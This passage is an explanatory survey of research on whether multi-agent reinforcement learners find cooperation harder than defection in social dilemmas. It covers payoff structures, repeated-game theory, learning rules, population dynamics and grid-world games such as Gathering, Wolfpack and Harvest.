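# Is Cooperation Harder for Learning Agents to Acquire than Defection?

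## What does it mean for cooperation to be harder to learn than defection?

In multi-agent learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, several agents learn in the same environment, each adjusting its behaviour as the others adjust theirs. The agents may share a single reward, as a team does, or one agent's gain may be another's loss, as in chess. Mixed-motive settings lie between these: each agent has its own reward, and has reasons both to cooperate with the others and to exploit them.

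A common view is that agents left to learn in mixed-motive settings drift towards exploiting one another. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) states that agents that learn separately often become greedy and end up defecting against one another unless someone modifies their rewards. This could be due to learning itself or to the games and learning methods that researchers have tried most. To tell which, we need to define "harder to learn", which can mean several things.

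### Social dilemmas

In a social dilemma, everyone does better if everyone cooperates, but each has a reason, greed or fear, to defect. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times in 1950, and that Albert Tucker later supplied the story. In it, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and invites each to confess. Each suspect is better off confessing whatever the other does, but if both confess, both do worse than if both had kept silent.

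Researchers describe such games with four payoffs. R is the reward each player gets when both cooperate, and P the punishment each gets when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count a game as a social dilemma when four conditions hold:

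- R > P, so both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
- R > S, so a player prefers mutual cooperation to being exploited.
- 2R > T + S, so steady cooperation pays better than taking turns at exploiting each other.
- Either T > R, which is greed, or P > S, which is fear, or both.

The fourth condition separates three standard games. These are the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues use for them:

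| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T > R) | Fear (P > S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | yes | no |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | no | yes |

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and swerving counts as cooperating. A driver does better to hold straight if the other swerves, but to swerve if the other holds straight, since swerving then gives a payoff of 1 rather than 0. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, and either can leave to catch a hare alone. Hunters have a reason to leave only if they doubt their partner will stay, since hunting the stag together gives each a payoff of 4, while leaving for the hare gives 3.

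The three games therefore differ in their Nash equilibria, the combinations of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Chicken has two equilibria in which one player swerves and the other does not, plus one in which both choose at random. The Stag Hunt has an equilibrium where both cooperate and another where both defect, and a player's best choice depends on how likely it thinks the partner is to cooperate. With the payoffs above, cooperating is better once that probability passes one half. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, defecting (hunting hare) earns 3 whatever the partner does, and the probability has to pass three quarters.

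The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some game theorists object to using the Prisoner's Dilemma as a model of the problem of cooperation, because the cooperative outcome is not an equilibrium in a true Prisoner's Dilemma and so the "problem" has no solution. The objection also applies to learning agents. An agent that learns to defect in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma has correctly maximised its reward, so its defection shouldn't count as a difficulty in learning. A fair comparison of how hard cooperation and defection are to learn needs a game in which cooperation is also stable.

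### What repetition changes

Repeating the game many times can make cooperation stable, but not if both players know which round is the last. They defect in the last round because it is an ordinary single-round game. Since their choices in the round before can't change that, they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, call this the classic example of how a fixed end shrinks the set of equilibria.

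When a game has no known last round, defecting now can lower a player's later rewards. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the next round's reward counts relative to this round's. It can also stand for the chance that the game continues for another round. Suppose both players use grim trigger, the strategy of cooperating until the co-player defects and defecting ever after. A player who keeps cooperating earns 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − γ) in total. A player who defects earns 4 now and 1 in every later round, worth 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good when γ is one third or more. In general, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P), the immediate gain from defecting divided by the difference between the payoffs for exploiting a cooperator and for mutual defection.

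The folk theorem generalises this. A player's minimum is the payoff that the others can hold it down to. If the players care enough about the future, any outcome they can jointly achieve that gives each of them more than its minimum is an equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game. In Fudenberg and Maskin's proof, the players follow the agreed course until one of them departs from it, and the others then hold that player to its minimum forever, so it loses more than it gained. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the minimum is 1, because a player can always secure that much by defecting. The punishment is credible there because mutual defection is itself an equilibrium, so no punisher gains by returning to cooperation alone.

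But the folk theorem allows equilibria with mutual cooperation in every round, in half the rounds, or in none. Against a co-player who always defects, even a very patient player loses a point each time it cooperates and gains nothing later. So repetition adds cooperative equilibria without removing the one in which both players always defect. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning*, trace social dilemmas in learning to this abundance of poor equilibria in mixed-motive games. The folk theorem describes only where players could settle, and where two agents that begin by moving at random will end up depends on how they learn.

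### How the agents learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a reward, and changes its policy (its rule for choosing actions from what it observes) to collect more reward over time. Nobody shows it the right action, so it has to learn by trying different ones.

Q-learning does this by keeping an estimate, Q(s,a), of the long-run reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step the agent moves the estimate part of the way towards what it has just experienced:

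Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here r is the reward received, s′ is the new situation, and α sets the size of the adjustment. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. For example, an agent might ignore the future (γ = 0), have α = 0.1 and estimate the value of cooperating at 2. If it cooperates and its co-player defects, it receives 0 and lowers that estimate to 1.8. A Q-learner usually picks the action with the highest estimate but occasionally picks at random to explore.

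Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly instead of choosing the action with the highest estimate. The policy has numerical parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, and the agent shifts them so that actions that brought more reward become more likely. Either method can be used by an independent learner, an agent that improves its own reward and treats the other agents as part of its surroundings. Those surroundings keep changing because the other agents are learning too. Leibo and colleagues describe independence as a kind of bounded rationality in which the agents "do no recursive reasoning about one another's learning". An independent learner can find out that defecting brings more reward today, but it does not work out that this will teach its co-player to defect tomorrow.

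Most experiments train agents by self-play, against copies of themselves or against agents learning alongside them. This is convenient, but each agent encounters only partners whose training histories are much like its own.

What the agent can observe also matters. An agent that cannot see the previous round cannot reward cooperation or punish defection, so the repeated game is effectively a single round for it. In *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008) draw a similar distinction between models of human learning in which players learn only which move to make and those in which they learn which strategy to follow over the whole game.

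### The main strategies

Six strategies recur throughout the research on repeated dilemmas. All of them except always-defect begin by cooperating. The table gives the probability that each cooperates in the next round, depending on what happened in the last one:

| Strategy | Both cooperated | Only the co-player defected | Only the player itself defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
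| Always-cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pavlov | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Tit-for-tat, which copies the co-player's last move, won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, but it is known to handle mistakes poorly. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other retaliates, and the two then take turns defecting. Even a small error rate lowers their long-run average to that of players who move at random, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. With the payoffs used here, that average is 2 points a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

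Generous tit-for-tat breaks the cycle by sometimes forgiving a defection. If it forgives too often, stingier strategies begin to benefit from its generosity. A formula due to Per Molander uses the payoffs to set the maximum probability of forgiving, which is the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P). Here both are two thirds.

Pavlov cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. It therefore repeats a move that earned 3 or 4 points and changes one that earned 0 or 1, which is why it is also called win-stay, lose-shift. Nowak and Sigmund proposed it in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993), stressing that it corrects occasional mistakes and exploits unconditional cooperators. If two Pavlov players are cooperating and one defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and cooperate in the one after.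 Pavlov does badly against always-defect because it alternates between cooperating and defecting, averaging 0.5 points a round while the defector averages 2.5.

Such strategies can be summarized by their degree of reciprocity, meaning how much more likely an agent is to cooperate after its co-player cooperated than after it defected. This is 1 for tit-for-tat, one third for generous tit-for-tat, and 0 for always-cooperate and always-defect. Counting cooperative moves doesn't always distinguish reciprocal from unconditional cooperation. Two tit-for-tat players make the same moves as two unconditional cooperators, and each player earns 3 points per round, until one of them meets a defector.

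### Four meanings of "harder"

Cooperation may be harder to *find*, in that agents starting from roughly random behaviour reach it less often than defection, or more slowly. One reason to expect this is that defecting is rewarded from the first step, whereas reciprocity is rewarded only if the co-player reciprocates, so two agents may have to change together before either gains. Evidence on this sense of "harder" includes mathematical analysis of learning rules, large numbers of training runs in simple games, and simulations of pricing algorithms, where the "cooperators" are sellers who keep prices high at their customers' expense. Experiments with messages are also relevant, since talking might help agents change at the same time.

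Cooperation may also be harder to *carry out* than defection. Experiments with matrix games such as those above cannot test this, because cooperating and defecting are single moves that take no skill. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) studies the difficulty of learning to execute a strategy separately from the payoffs. This requires sequential social dilemmas, which play out over many steps and in which cooperating and defecting are whole courses of behaviour.

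To decide whether a game of this sort is a dilemma, the researchers choose a measure of behaviour, such as aggressiveness. They class policies below one threshold as cooperative and policies above a higher one as defecting, and leave those in between unclassified. They then play the two kinds against each other, enter the average payoffs as R, P, S and T, and check the four conditions. The grid-world games Gathering and Wolfpack are the standard cases, and Diplomacy and bargaining games also demand skill. In all of these games, a low rate of cooperation may mean that the agents lack the incentive to cooperate or that they lack the ability.

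Cooperation can also be hard to maintain after agents learn it. They continue to explore, make mistakes and meet defectors, and their strategies may also drift. Among partners who all cooperate, tit-for-tat earns no more than always-cooperate, so the reward doesn't prevent agents from drifting from the first to the second, and defectors can then exploit a population of unconditional cooperators. To test whether cooperation lasts, researchers have to continue training after it appears, or start with agents that already cooperate and disturb them.

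Last, cooperation may be harder to *extend* to new partners. Always-defect needs no knowledge of its partner and never earns less than 1 a round. Du and colleagues write that a cooperative agent facing strangers must reciprocate with like-minded partners while resisting exploitation by others, and must adapt when it meets unfamiliar conventions. High scores in self-play don't show that an agent can do this. The proper test is to pair trained agents with partners that were absent from their training. Language-model agents have learned from a great deal of human writing before they play a single game, so experiments with them can test whether cooperation survives further training and extends to new partners, but provide little evidence about whether an agent starting from scratch would learn to cooperate.

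These difficulties can occur separately. Agents might rarely discover cooperation but reliably keep cooperating once they do, or they might easily learn to cooperate with one partner but fail with another.

The claim that cooperation is *intrinsically* harder is stronger than any of these. It requires the difficulty to persist across learning rules and across games, including games with greed but no fear and games with fear but no greed, when the agents have enough memory and patience for cooperation to be an equilibrium. If the difficulty disappears when the agents can see the last round, or when they learn by another method, the set-up is the cause.

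Likewise, agents' success in learning to cooperate counts against the claim only if they still faced a social dilemma. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, each agent's training reward is the sum of both players' payoffs. Each agent then gets 6 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection, and 4 when only one of them cooperates. Cooperating now earns more than defecting whether the other agent cooperates (6 rather than 4) or defects (4 rather than 2). These agents no longer face a social dilemma, so their learning to cooperate is evidence about how to remove a dilemma, not about how hard it is to learn to cooperate in one.

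## Why do simple self-interested learners tend to end in mutual defection?

Simple learners tend to defect for two reasons. First, defection is the dominant choice in any single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, meaning that it earns more than cooperation whatever the co-player does, and many learning algorithms compare only these single-round payoffs. A learner that takes the whole repeated game into account avoids this problem. Second, agents that are still behaving more or less at random seldom return cooperation, so even a learner with that foresight loses by cooperating with them.

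### Learners that avoid dominated actions

In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) define a broad class of algorithms by a weak requirement. They call an action δ-dominated, for some small δ, if one other action would have earned strictly more against the co-players' actual moves in at least a fraction 1 − δ of the rounds so far. A learner is "domination-avoiding" if it almost stops playing such actions, whatever its co-players do. Formally, for every ε > 0 there must be some δ > 0 such that, over a long enough run, the chance that the learner plays a δ-dominated action in a randomly chosen round is at most ε.

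Nisan and Zerah's main theorem relies on iterated elimination, a standard procedure in game theory. The procedure removes every action that earns strictly less than some other action no matter what the co-players do, then repeats on the smaller game that remains. They prove that when every player is a domination-avoiding learner, the share of rounds in which the players choose eliminated actions goes to zero. The learners first abandon the actions that are worse against everything. Actions that made sense only as replies to those now earn less than an alternative in nearly every round, so the learners abandon them too, and so on.

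In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating earns less than defecting in every round, whatever the co-player does, so a domination-avoiding learner must almost entirely stop cooperating. The definition covers every sequence of co-player moves, so this is true even if the co-player isn't learning. Against tit-for-tat, such a learner ends up defecting almost always, tit-for-tat retaliates, and the learner earns about 1 point a round instead of the 3 it would have earned by steadily cooperating.

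The class contains many textbook algorithms:

- Fictitious play, in which a player makes its best reply to the mix of moves its co-players have used so far.
- Mean-based learners, which come to avoid any action whose average past reward is clearly below another's. Well-known examples are multiplicative weights with a fixed learning rate, follow-the-perturbed-leader and EXP3.
- Multiplicative weights with a learning rate that shrinks over time, which is not mean-based.
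- Learners with no internal regret, meaning that in the long run they could not have gained by replacing every use of one action with another.

*Mean-based algorithms* (2026) summarises a stronger result by Durmann and colleagues for mean-based learners. The learners' behaviour itself, and not just its average over time, converges to the actions that survive elimination.

A learner with no external regret meets the weaker standard that no single fixed action would have done better over the whole history. Nisan and Zerah show that this does not guarantee competition in a market game, where two such learners can keep prices arbitrarily high. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, the standard does rule out steady cooperation. With the payoffs used so far, each act of cooperation earns exactly one point less than defecting would have earned in that round, so a learner that keeps cooperating at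 any steady rate would have scored higher by always defecting against the same moves.

In the Stag Hunt and Chicken, each move is the better reply to one of the co-player's moves, so neither move is dominated and elimination removes nothing. The dominance argument therefore explains defection in games with both greed and fear, but doesn't settle what happens in games with only one of them.

### Why memory does not help, and foresight can

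An agent must see the previous round to reciprocate, but Nisan and Zerah prove that this memory does not stop these learners from defecting. Suppose a learner runs four separate copies of a domination-avoiding algorithm, one for each possible outcome of the last round. The copy that acts after mutual cooperation could in principle learn to keep cooperating, but it learns to defect because defecting earns it one point more in any given round. The other three copies learn to defect for the same reason. The learner can tell the four situations apart, but it judges each action only by what it earns in the current round. The general proof covers any finite number of such contexts. An action that earns less than another in almost every round overall must also do so in almost every round of any context that comes up often, and rare contexts affect too few rounds to change the result.

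Foresight does take a learner outside the class of domination-avoiding learners. A Q-learner counts both the reward it just received and the discounted value of the situation its action leads to. With γ = 0.9 and a co-player that plays grim trigger, continuing to cooperate after mutual cooperation is worth 30 in total, while defecting is worth only 13. Once its estimates are accurate, the Q-learner keeps cooperating, even though defecting would have earned more in any single one of those rounds. A domination-avoiding learner cannot do this, and Nisan and Zerah compare it to a child who fails the marshmallow test, a psychological experiment on delaying gratification. They also use foresight to explain why some Q-learning pricing algorithms settle on high prices, a case covered in a later section.

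Foresight makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyse pairs of Q-learners in the donation game, a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the co-player a larger benefit b. (The payoffs used so far are those of a donation game with c = 1 and b = 3, with one point added to each.) If the learners can see the last round, mutual grim trigger can be stable when the discount factor γ > c/b, and mutual Pavlov when γ > c/(b − c). Mutual defection is an equilibrium whatever the value of γ. When the benefit is only twice the cost, the threshold for Pavlov is 1, which no discount factor exceeds, so only grim trigger remains, and exploratory moves easily disrupt it.

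In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) found that under more favorable conditions, Q-learners that never stop exploring can spend most of their time on cooperative strategies.

Even short-sighted Q-learners sometimes cooperate, although defecting would earn them more. In the single-round donation game, Geng and colleagues found a resting point at which each learner values the two actions equally and cooperates more often than it defects. This point exists only if the exploration rate is below 1 − √(c/b), about 0.29 when c/b is one half, and learners reach it only from optimistic starting estimates. Geng and colleagues attribute the cooperation to too little exploration and biased estimates.

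### Co-players that do not respond

A learner may fully account for retaliation and still move towards defection. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, studied learners whose payoff is the long-run average over an endlessly repeated donation game. Each strategy consists of p, the probability of cooperating after the co-player cooperated, and q, the probability of cooperating after the co-player defected, which they call forgiveness. The degree of reciprocity is r = p − q. At each learning step, an agent shifts p and q slightly along the gradient, the direction that raises its payoff fastest, which it knows exactly.

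Suppose that players 1 and 2 cooperate in long-run proportions x₁ and x₂ of the rounds. Player 1 pays c whenever it cooperates and gains b whenever player 2 does, so its payoff is bx₂ − cx₁. Player 2 cooperates with probability q₂ after a defection, and with a probability higher by r₂ after a cooperation. Its overall rate of cooperation is therefore x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁. Putting this into the payoff gives

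payoff to player 1 = bq₂ + (br₂ − c)x₁

Player 1 has no control over the first term. Each extra unit of cooperation lowers player 1's payoff by c and raises it by br₂, so the second term rises with player 1's cooperation only if the co-player's degree of reciprocity, r₂, exceeds c/b. Unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors both have a degree of reciprocity of 0, so the learner does best to defect against either.

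Player 1's strategy enters this formula only through x₁, the amount it cooperates, so being responsive brings it no extra benefit. Responsiveness would help by giving the co-player a reason to learn to cooperate, but a simple gradient learner ignores its co-player's learning. Learning-aware agents, discussed in a later section, try to account for that effect.

How likely is a co-player to pass the test at the start of learning? Let b = 1 and c = 0.5, so that the threshold is one half, and draw p and q independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Plotted on a square, the strategies with p − q > c/b fill a triangle in one corner whose two equal sides have length 1 − c/b. Their share is

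(1 − c/b)²/2 = (0.5)²/2 = 1/8

So only one co-player in eight is responsive enough to make cooperation worthwhile. The share rises to 2/9 when b = 3 and c = 1. It never reaches one half, however small c is relative to b, because half of all random strategies are at least as likely to cooperate after a defection as after a cooperation.

Counting co-players understates the influence of strong reciprocators, however. If both players are responsive, an extra cooperation by one prompts a cooperation by the other, which prompts another in return. These effects add up to a factor of 1/(1 − r₁r₂), whose square appears in the gradient. For a learner with r₁ = 0.9, the squared factor is about 28 against an equally responsive co-player and 1 against an unresponsive one. A few strong reciprocators can therefore outweigh many unresponsive co-players if the learner is itself responsive, but they don't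 at the start. Wolfe and Plotkin calculated the average gradient against an even spread of strategies with b = 1 and c = 0.5, and found that it points towards lower p and lower q from every strategy, including tit-for-tat.

### Pairs of learners

Earlier experiments had already shown that pairs of learners can fail to cooperate even in conditions that should favour it. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, trained two policy-gradient agents on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and varied the temptation to defect. Each game continued with probability 0.95 after every round and opened as though both players had just cooperated. The agents could see the last round, so tit-for-tat, grim trigger and Pavlov were all available to them. Cooperation emerged robustly only when the temptation was so low that cooperating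 was the better move whatever the co-player did, which meant the game was no longer a dilemma.

Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained selfish agents on two richer games. In Coins, two players move around a grid and earn a point for any coin they pick up, but taking a coin of the other player's colour makes that player lose two points. In 100 training runs, selfish agents learned to grab every coin. When two of these agents played each other, they averaged 2 points a game, compared with 68 for agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards. A version of the video game Pong, in which a player who scores gains one point and the other loses two, gave a similar result in 18 runs. Both experiments are weaker evidence than the matrix-game runs. The selfish agents saw the current state of the game but had no memory of how the co-player had behaved, and Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that agents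 cannot maintain cooperation in these games without such a memory. In the matrix games, the agents could have reciprocated but did not learn to.

McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021), in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, found the same tendency among gradient learners with one-round memory. They sorted 1,000 learners into fixed pairs, with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Across 100 runs, the average payoff fell to slightly above 1, because only a few pairs learned to cooperate.

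### When learners differ in speed

Wolfe and Plotkin's main experiment used a population of 2,500 agents instead of a pair. The agents began with random strategies, and each updated against the whole population at once, with b = 1 and c = 0.5. In one version every agent had a learning rate of 0.2, while in the other the rates ranged evenly from 0.01 to 0.39, with the same average. The two versions were otherwise identical, with the same game, payoffs and selfish learning rule. The population with equal rates ended in always-defect. The one with varied rates moved to generous tit-for-tat and earned nearly as much as unconditional cooperators would.

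Wolfe and Plotkin divide the process into four stages. At first, forgiveness (q) collapses. All agents begin to cooperate less, and the fast learners soon reach the lowest levels of both forgiveness and readiness to return cooperation (p). A slow learner surrounded by these defectors rarely meets a cooperative move, so its value of p hardly affects its payoff, while forgiving all those defections greatly reduces it. In a population made up entirely of always-defect agents, q falls 999 times as fast as p. A slow learner that started with a high p and has changed little so far therefore loses its forgiveness but keeps its readiness to return cooperation, and ends up close to tit-for-tat.

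In the second stage, every agent has minimal forgiveness and they differ only in p. The spread of p at this point largely decides the outcome. Wolfe and Plotkin prove a condition under which all the agents gain by raising p, as long as forgiveness stays at its minimum. For a population split between tit-for-tat and always-defect, this condition requires a tit-for-tat share of about one third when c/b is one half. They also prove a condition under which everyone must end at always-defect, and the population with equal learning rates met it by step 1,900. That population had at first had a higher average p than the varied one, but it lacked agents with a very high p.

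To check that the spread of p was responsible, Wolfe and Plotkin switched the learning rates at the start of this stage. When they gave all agents the same low rate, a population that had arrived with varied rates still reached generous tit-for-tat. When they varied the rates, a population that had arrived with equal rates still ended in defection. Differences in learning rate therefore matter early on, while they can still preserve strong reciprocators.

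Third, the population moves to one of the two outcomes. On the cooperative path, the agents closest to tit-for-tat become more forgiving first, which makes cooperation advantageous for the others. By step 5,800, every agent had the maximum p, and average forgiveness was 0.41. The theorem doesn't cover this part of the cooperative path, because the population had begun to forgive again before it met the condition for cooperation. The evidence for the cooperative outcome comes from simulations, whereas Wolfe and Plotkin have proved part of the route to defection.

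In the last stage the population settles around generous tit-for-tat, with p close to 1 and q close to 1 − c/b, here one half. The degree of reciprocity is then exactly c/b, so br₂ − c is zero and no agent can gain by changing its strategy. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that this is the only resting point among populations in which every agent has the maximum p. The population approaches it very slowly. After 25,000 steps, one of the 2,500 agents was still trying exploitation, and the others were becoming less forgiving in response. In a follow-up simulation with 125 representative agents, faster learning and ten billion further steps, the population came closer but still did not reach the resting point exactly.

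### Shocks and noise

Generous tit-for-tat is a fragile resting point. If all the agents become slightly more forgiving, their reciprocity drops below c/b and an agent can gain by exploiting them. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that a population with equal learning rates can't recover from such a shift if its agents all move to the same strategy and take small enough steps. Every agent faces co-players as unresponsive as itself, so they all learn to cooperate less. When learning rates vary, the agents' strategies diverge after the first step, and the slow learners again preserve the high values of p that the population needs to recover.

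They then tested less orderly shocks in 500 simulations with equal rates and 500 with varied rates. In each, they started with 250 agents at generous tit-for-tat and moved a random fraction of them by at most 0.01 in random directions. Every agent in every population returned to the maximum p when rates varied, but none did when rates were equal. Because the displacements were so small, the experiment shows recovery from minor disturbances, not from an invasion by committed defectors.

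Random noise can have the same effect as varied learning rates. When Wolfe and Plotkin added small random changes to each update, a population with equal learning rates also settled near generous tit-for-tat. Isolated pairs did not benefit in this way. Of 1,000 noisy pairs, 98.9% had fallen below 5% cooperation by step 1,240, while the rest stayed near full cooperation. The comparison is not exact, because the noise added to the pairs was at least ten times smaller than the noise added to the populations. However, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, report that the random fluctuations of learning itself help two agents cooperate when they value future rewards and can see the previous round.

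### Is there a general law?

Nisan and Zerah's theorem applies only to learners that judge actions round by round, and it implies defection only where cooperation is dominated. No comparable law holds for learners that take the whole repeated game into account, since Wolfe and Plotkin got opposite outcomes from the same selfish rule in the same game by changing only how much the learning rates varied.

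Other changes to the population also reverse the result. When McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin matched their 1,000 learners at random before each learning step instead of keeping them in fixed pairs, the average payoff first fell and then rose to 3, the value of full cooperation, though each agent was as selfish as before. Geng and colleagues simulated agents that learn which reciprocal strategy to use, rewarding each strategy by its payoff against the current population. The population passed through always-defect and tit-for-tat to generous tit-for-tat, then cycled among several strategies while cooperation stayed close to 100%.

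Cooperation can evolve in a population of defectors because a few tit-for-tat mutants lose only one round to each defector and gain over many rounds whenever they meet one another. In Wolfe and Plotkin's population, the slow learners play much the same role as these mutants. These results undercut a 2018 argument by Lerer and Peysakhovich, who knew that cooperation can evolve among defectors but thought it clear that nothing similar could happen among learners. Their point is fair for two agents learning together, since neither has a third party to meet.

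Variety seems to matter for imitators too. Wolfe and Plotkin contrast their learners with populations that copy successful strategies, which in earlier models cycle endlessly between cooperation and defection. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, shows that this cycling is not inevitable. With 1,000 individuals and a new random strategy in 1% of updates, imitation led to the highest possible payoff in every Prisoner's Dilemma he tried. With 100 individuals and rare mutations, many of the same games stayed at low payoffs. New strategies shortened the periods of defection in populations of both sizes, but they lengthened the periods of cooperation only in the larger ones.

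These results don't show that selfish learning normally leads to cooperation. Variation in learning rates can preserve strong reciprocators but cannot create them, and Wolfe and Plotkin's populations started with every kind of strategy. At some low ratios of benefit to cost, no degree of variation produced cooperation. In populations of ten, outcomes were mixed over much of the range they tested. Their agents also used the exact gradient against the whole population, which real learners have to estimate from a limited number of games.

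In the gradient-learning experiments described here, pairs of agents tend strongly to defect, although a few pairs avoid it. This matters for the wider literature because researchers often train two agents against each other with identical settings. That setup has no slow learners to preserve reciprocity and no other partners among whom a reciprocator might find another reciprocator.

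## Is defection always the simpler behaviour to carry out?

In a sequential social dilemma, an agent has to learn whether to cooperate or defect and also how to do each. One of these behaviours may be much harder to learn than the other. Leibo and colleagues raised this possibility in 2017 with two grid-world games, Gathering and Wolfpack. Their results suggest that defecting takes more skill than cooperating in Gathering, but less in Wolfpack.

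### Gathering and Wolfpack

In Gathering, two players collect apples on a grid. Each apple gives a reward of 1 and grows back after a fixed number of steps. A player can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while. The shooter gets no direct reward for this but has the apples to itself while the rival is gone. Leibo and colleagues counted frequent use of the beam as defection and peaceful collecting as cooperation.

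In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are within that distance. Hunting together counts as cooperation and hunting alone as defection. The wolves learned to cooperate either by meeting first and then hunting together, or by having one find the prey and wait for the other.

Each agent learned independently using a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of every available action. The standard network was small, with two hidden layers of 32 units, and its input was an image of the squares around the agent. The agent could take eight actions: four moves, two turns, firing the beam and standing still. Agents started by acting entirely at random, and the share of random actions fell to 10% over training.

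In Gathering, Leibo and colleagues varied how fast the apples grew back and how long a player who was hit stayed out of the game. After 40 million training steps, agents fired more often when apples were scarcer or removals were longer. In Wolfpack, the wolves hunted together more when joint captures earned a larger reward, or when a wolf could be farther from a capture and still share in it.

Leibo and colleagues estimated R, P, S and T by playing trained cooperators and defectors against each other, to find out what kind of dilemma each setting contained. For Gathering, they took the cooperators from settings with plentiful apples and short removals, and the defectors from settings with scarce apples and long removals.

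Most of the Gathering settings that qualified as social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. The greed comes from the chance to remove a peaceful rival and take all the apples. The fear arises because a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never has time alone with the apples, whereas two aggressive players take turns removing each other, so each has some. The Wolfpack settings included Prisoner's Dilemmas, Chicken games and Stag Hunts.

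### Network size, experience and patience

When Leibo and colleagues gave the agents larger networks, defection rose in Gathering and fell in Wolfpack. An analysis based on payoffs alone would treat the two games as the same, because both contain a Prisoner's Dilemma. Leibo and colleagues attribute the difference to the skill each behaviour requires. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples while almost ignoring the other player, but to defect it must aim at a moving target. In Wolfpack, a defector can hunt alone and ignore its partner, while wolves that hunt together must coordinate their movements. In each game, the larger network led to more of the behaviour that needs coordination.

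This evidence is indirect. Leibo and colleagues compared two network sizes and inferred how difficult each behaviour was from how often it appeared, rather than measuring how long an agent takes to learn it. Cooperating was relatively easy in Gathering, but when further training changed how often agents fired, they almost always fired more.

In both games, agents that learned from a larger store of their recent experience defected less. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the extra experience helps Gathering players dodge the beam more than it helps them aim it, and gives wolves more opportunity to learn to coordinate.

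More patient agents, those with a higher discount factor, defected more. This is surprising because patience makes cooperation stable in the folk theorem. In Gathering, it probably happened because the benefit of removing a rival comes later. To an agent with a discount factor of 0.99, an apple 25 steps away is worth 0.78 of an immediate one. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is worth only 0.07, so the impatient agent has little reason to spend time aiming. When apples were extremely plentiful, even patient agents did not learn to fire, since one player could not have collected them all.

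The folk theorem relies on players who remember a defection and punish it. The agents in Gathering and Wolfpack chose actions from their current view and had no record of the other player's earlier behaviour. Greater patience therefore did little to deter defection through the threat of retaliation, but it increased the weight agents gave to the delayed gains from their own aggression.

Patience has the opposite effect in some simpler games. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2026), Q-learners on a two-dimensional lattice cooperated less as the discount factor fell, and hardly at all at 0.7 or below. *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (2018) describes a two-state Prisoner's Dilemma in which learners reached a high-reward outcome only above a critical discount factor. Even then, they reached it from one set of starting behaviours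 but not from uniformly random behaviour.

### Harvest and Cleanup

In Gathering, the apples grow back whatever the players do. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, studied a game in which players can destroy the supply. Researchers now call it Harvest. Each apple is again worth 1, but apples grow back faster when there are more of them nearby. In the original version, the chance that an empty spot regrows its apple in a given step depends on how many apples remain within two squares:

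| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 1% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% |
| More than 4 | 10% |

If players pick every apple in a patch, none grow back until the game restarts, so cooperating means leaving some unpicked. Players also have a beam that removes a rival for 25 steps.

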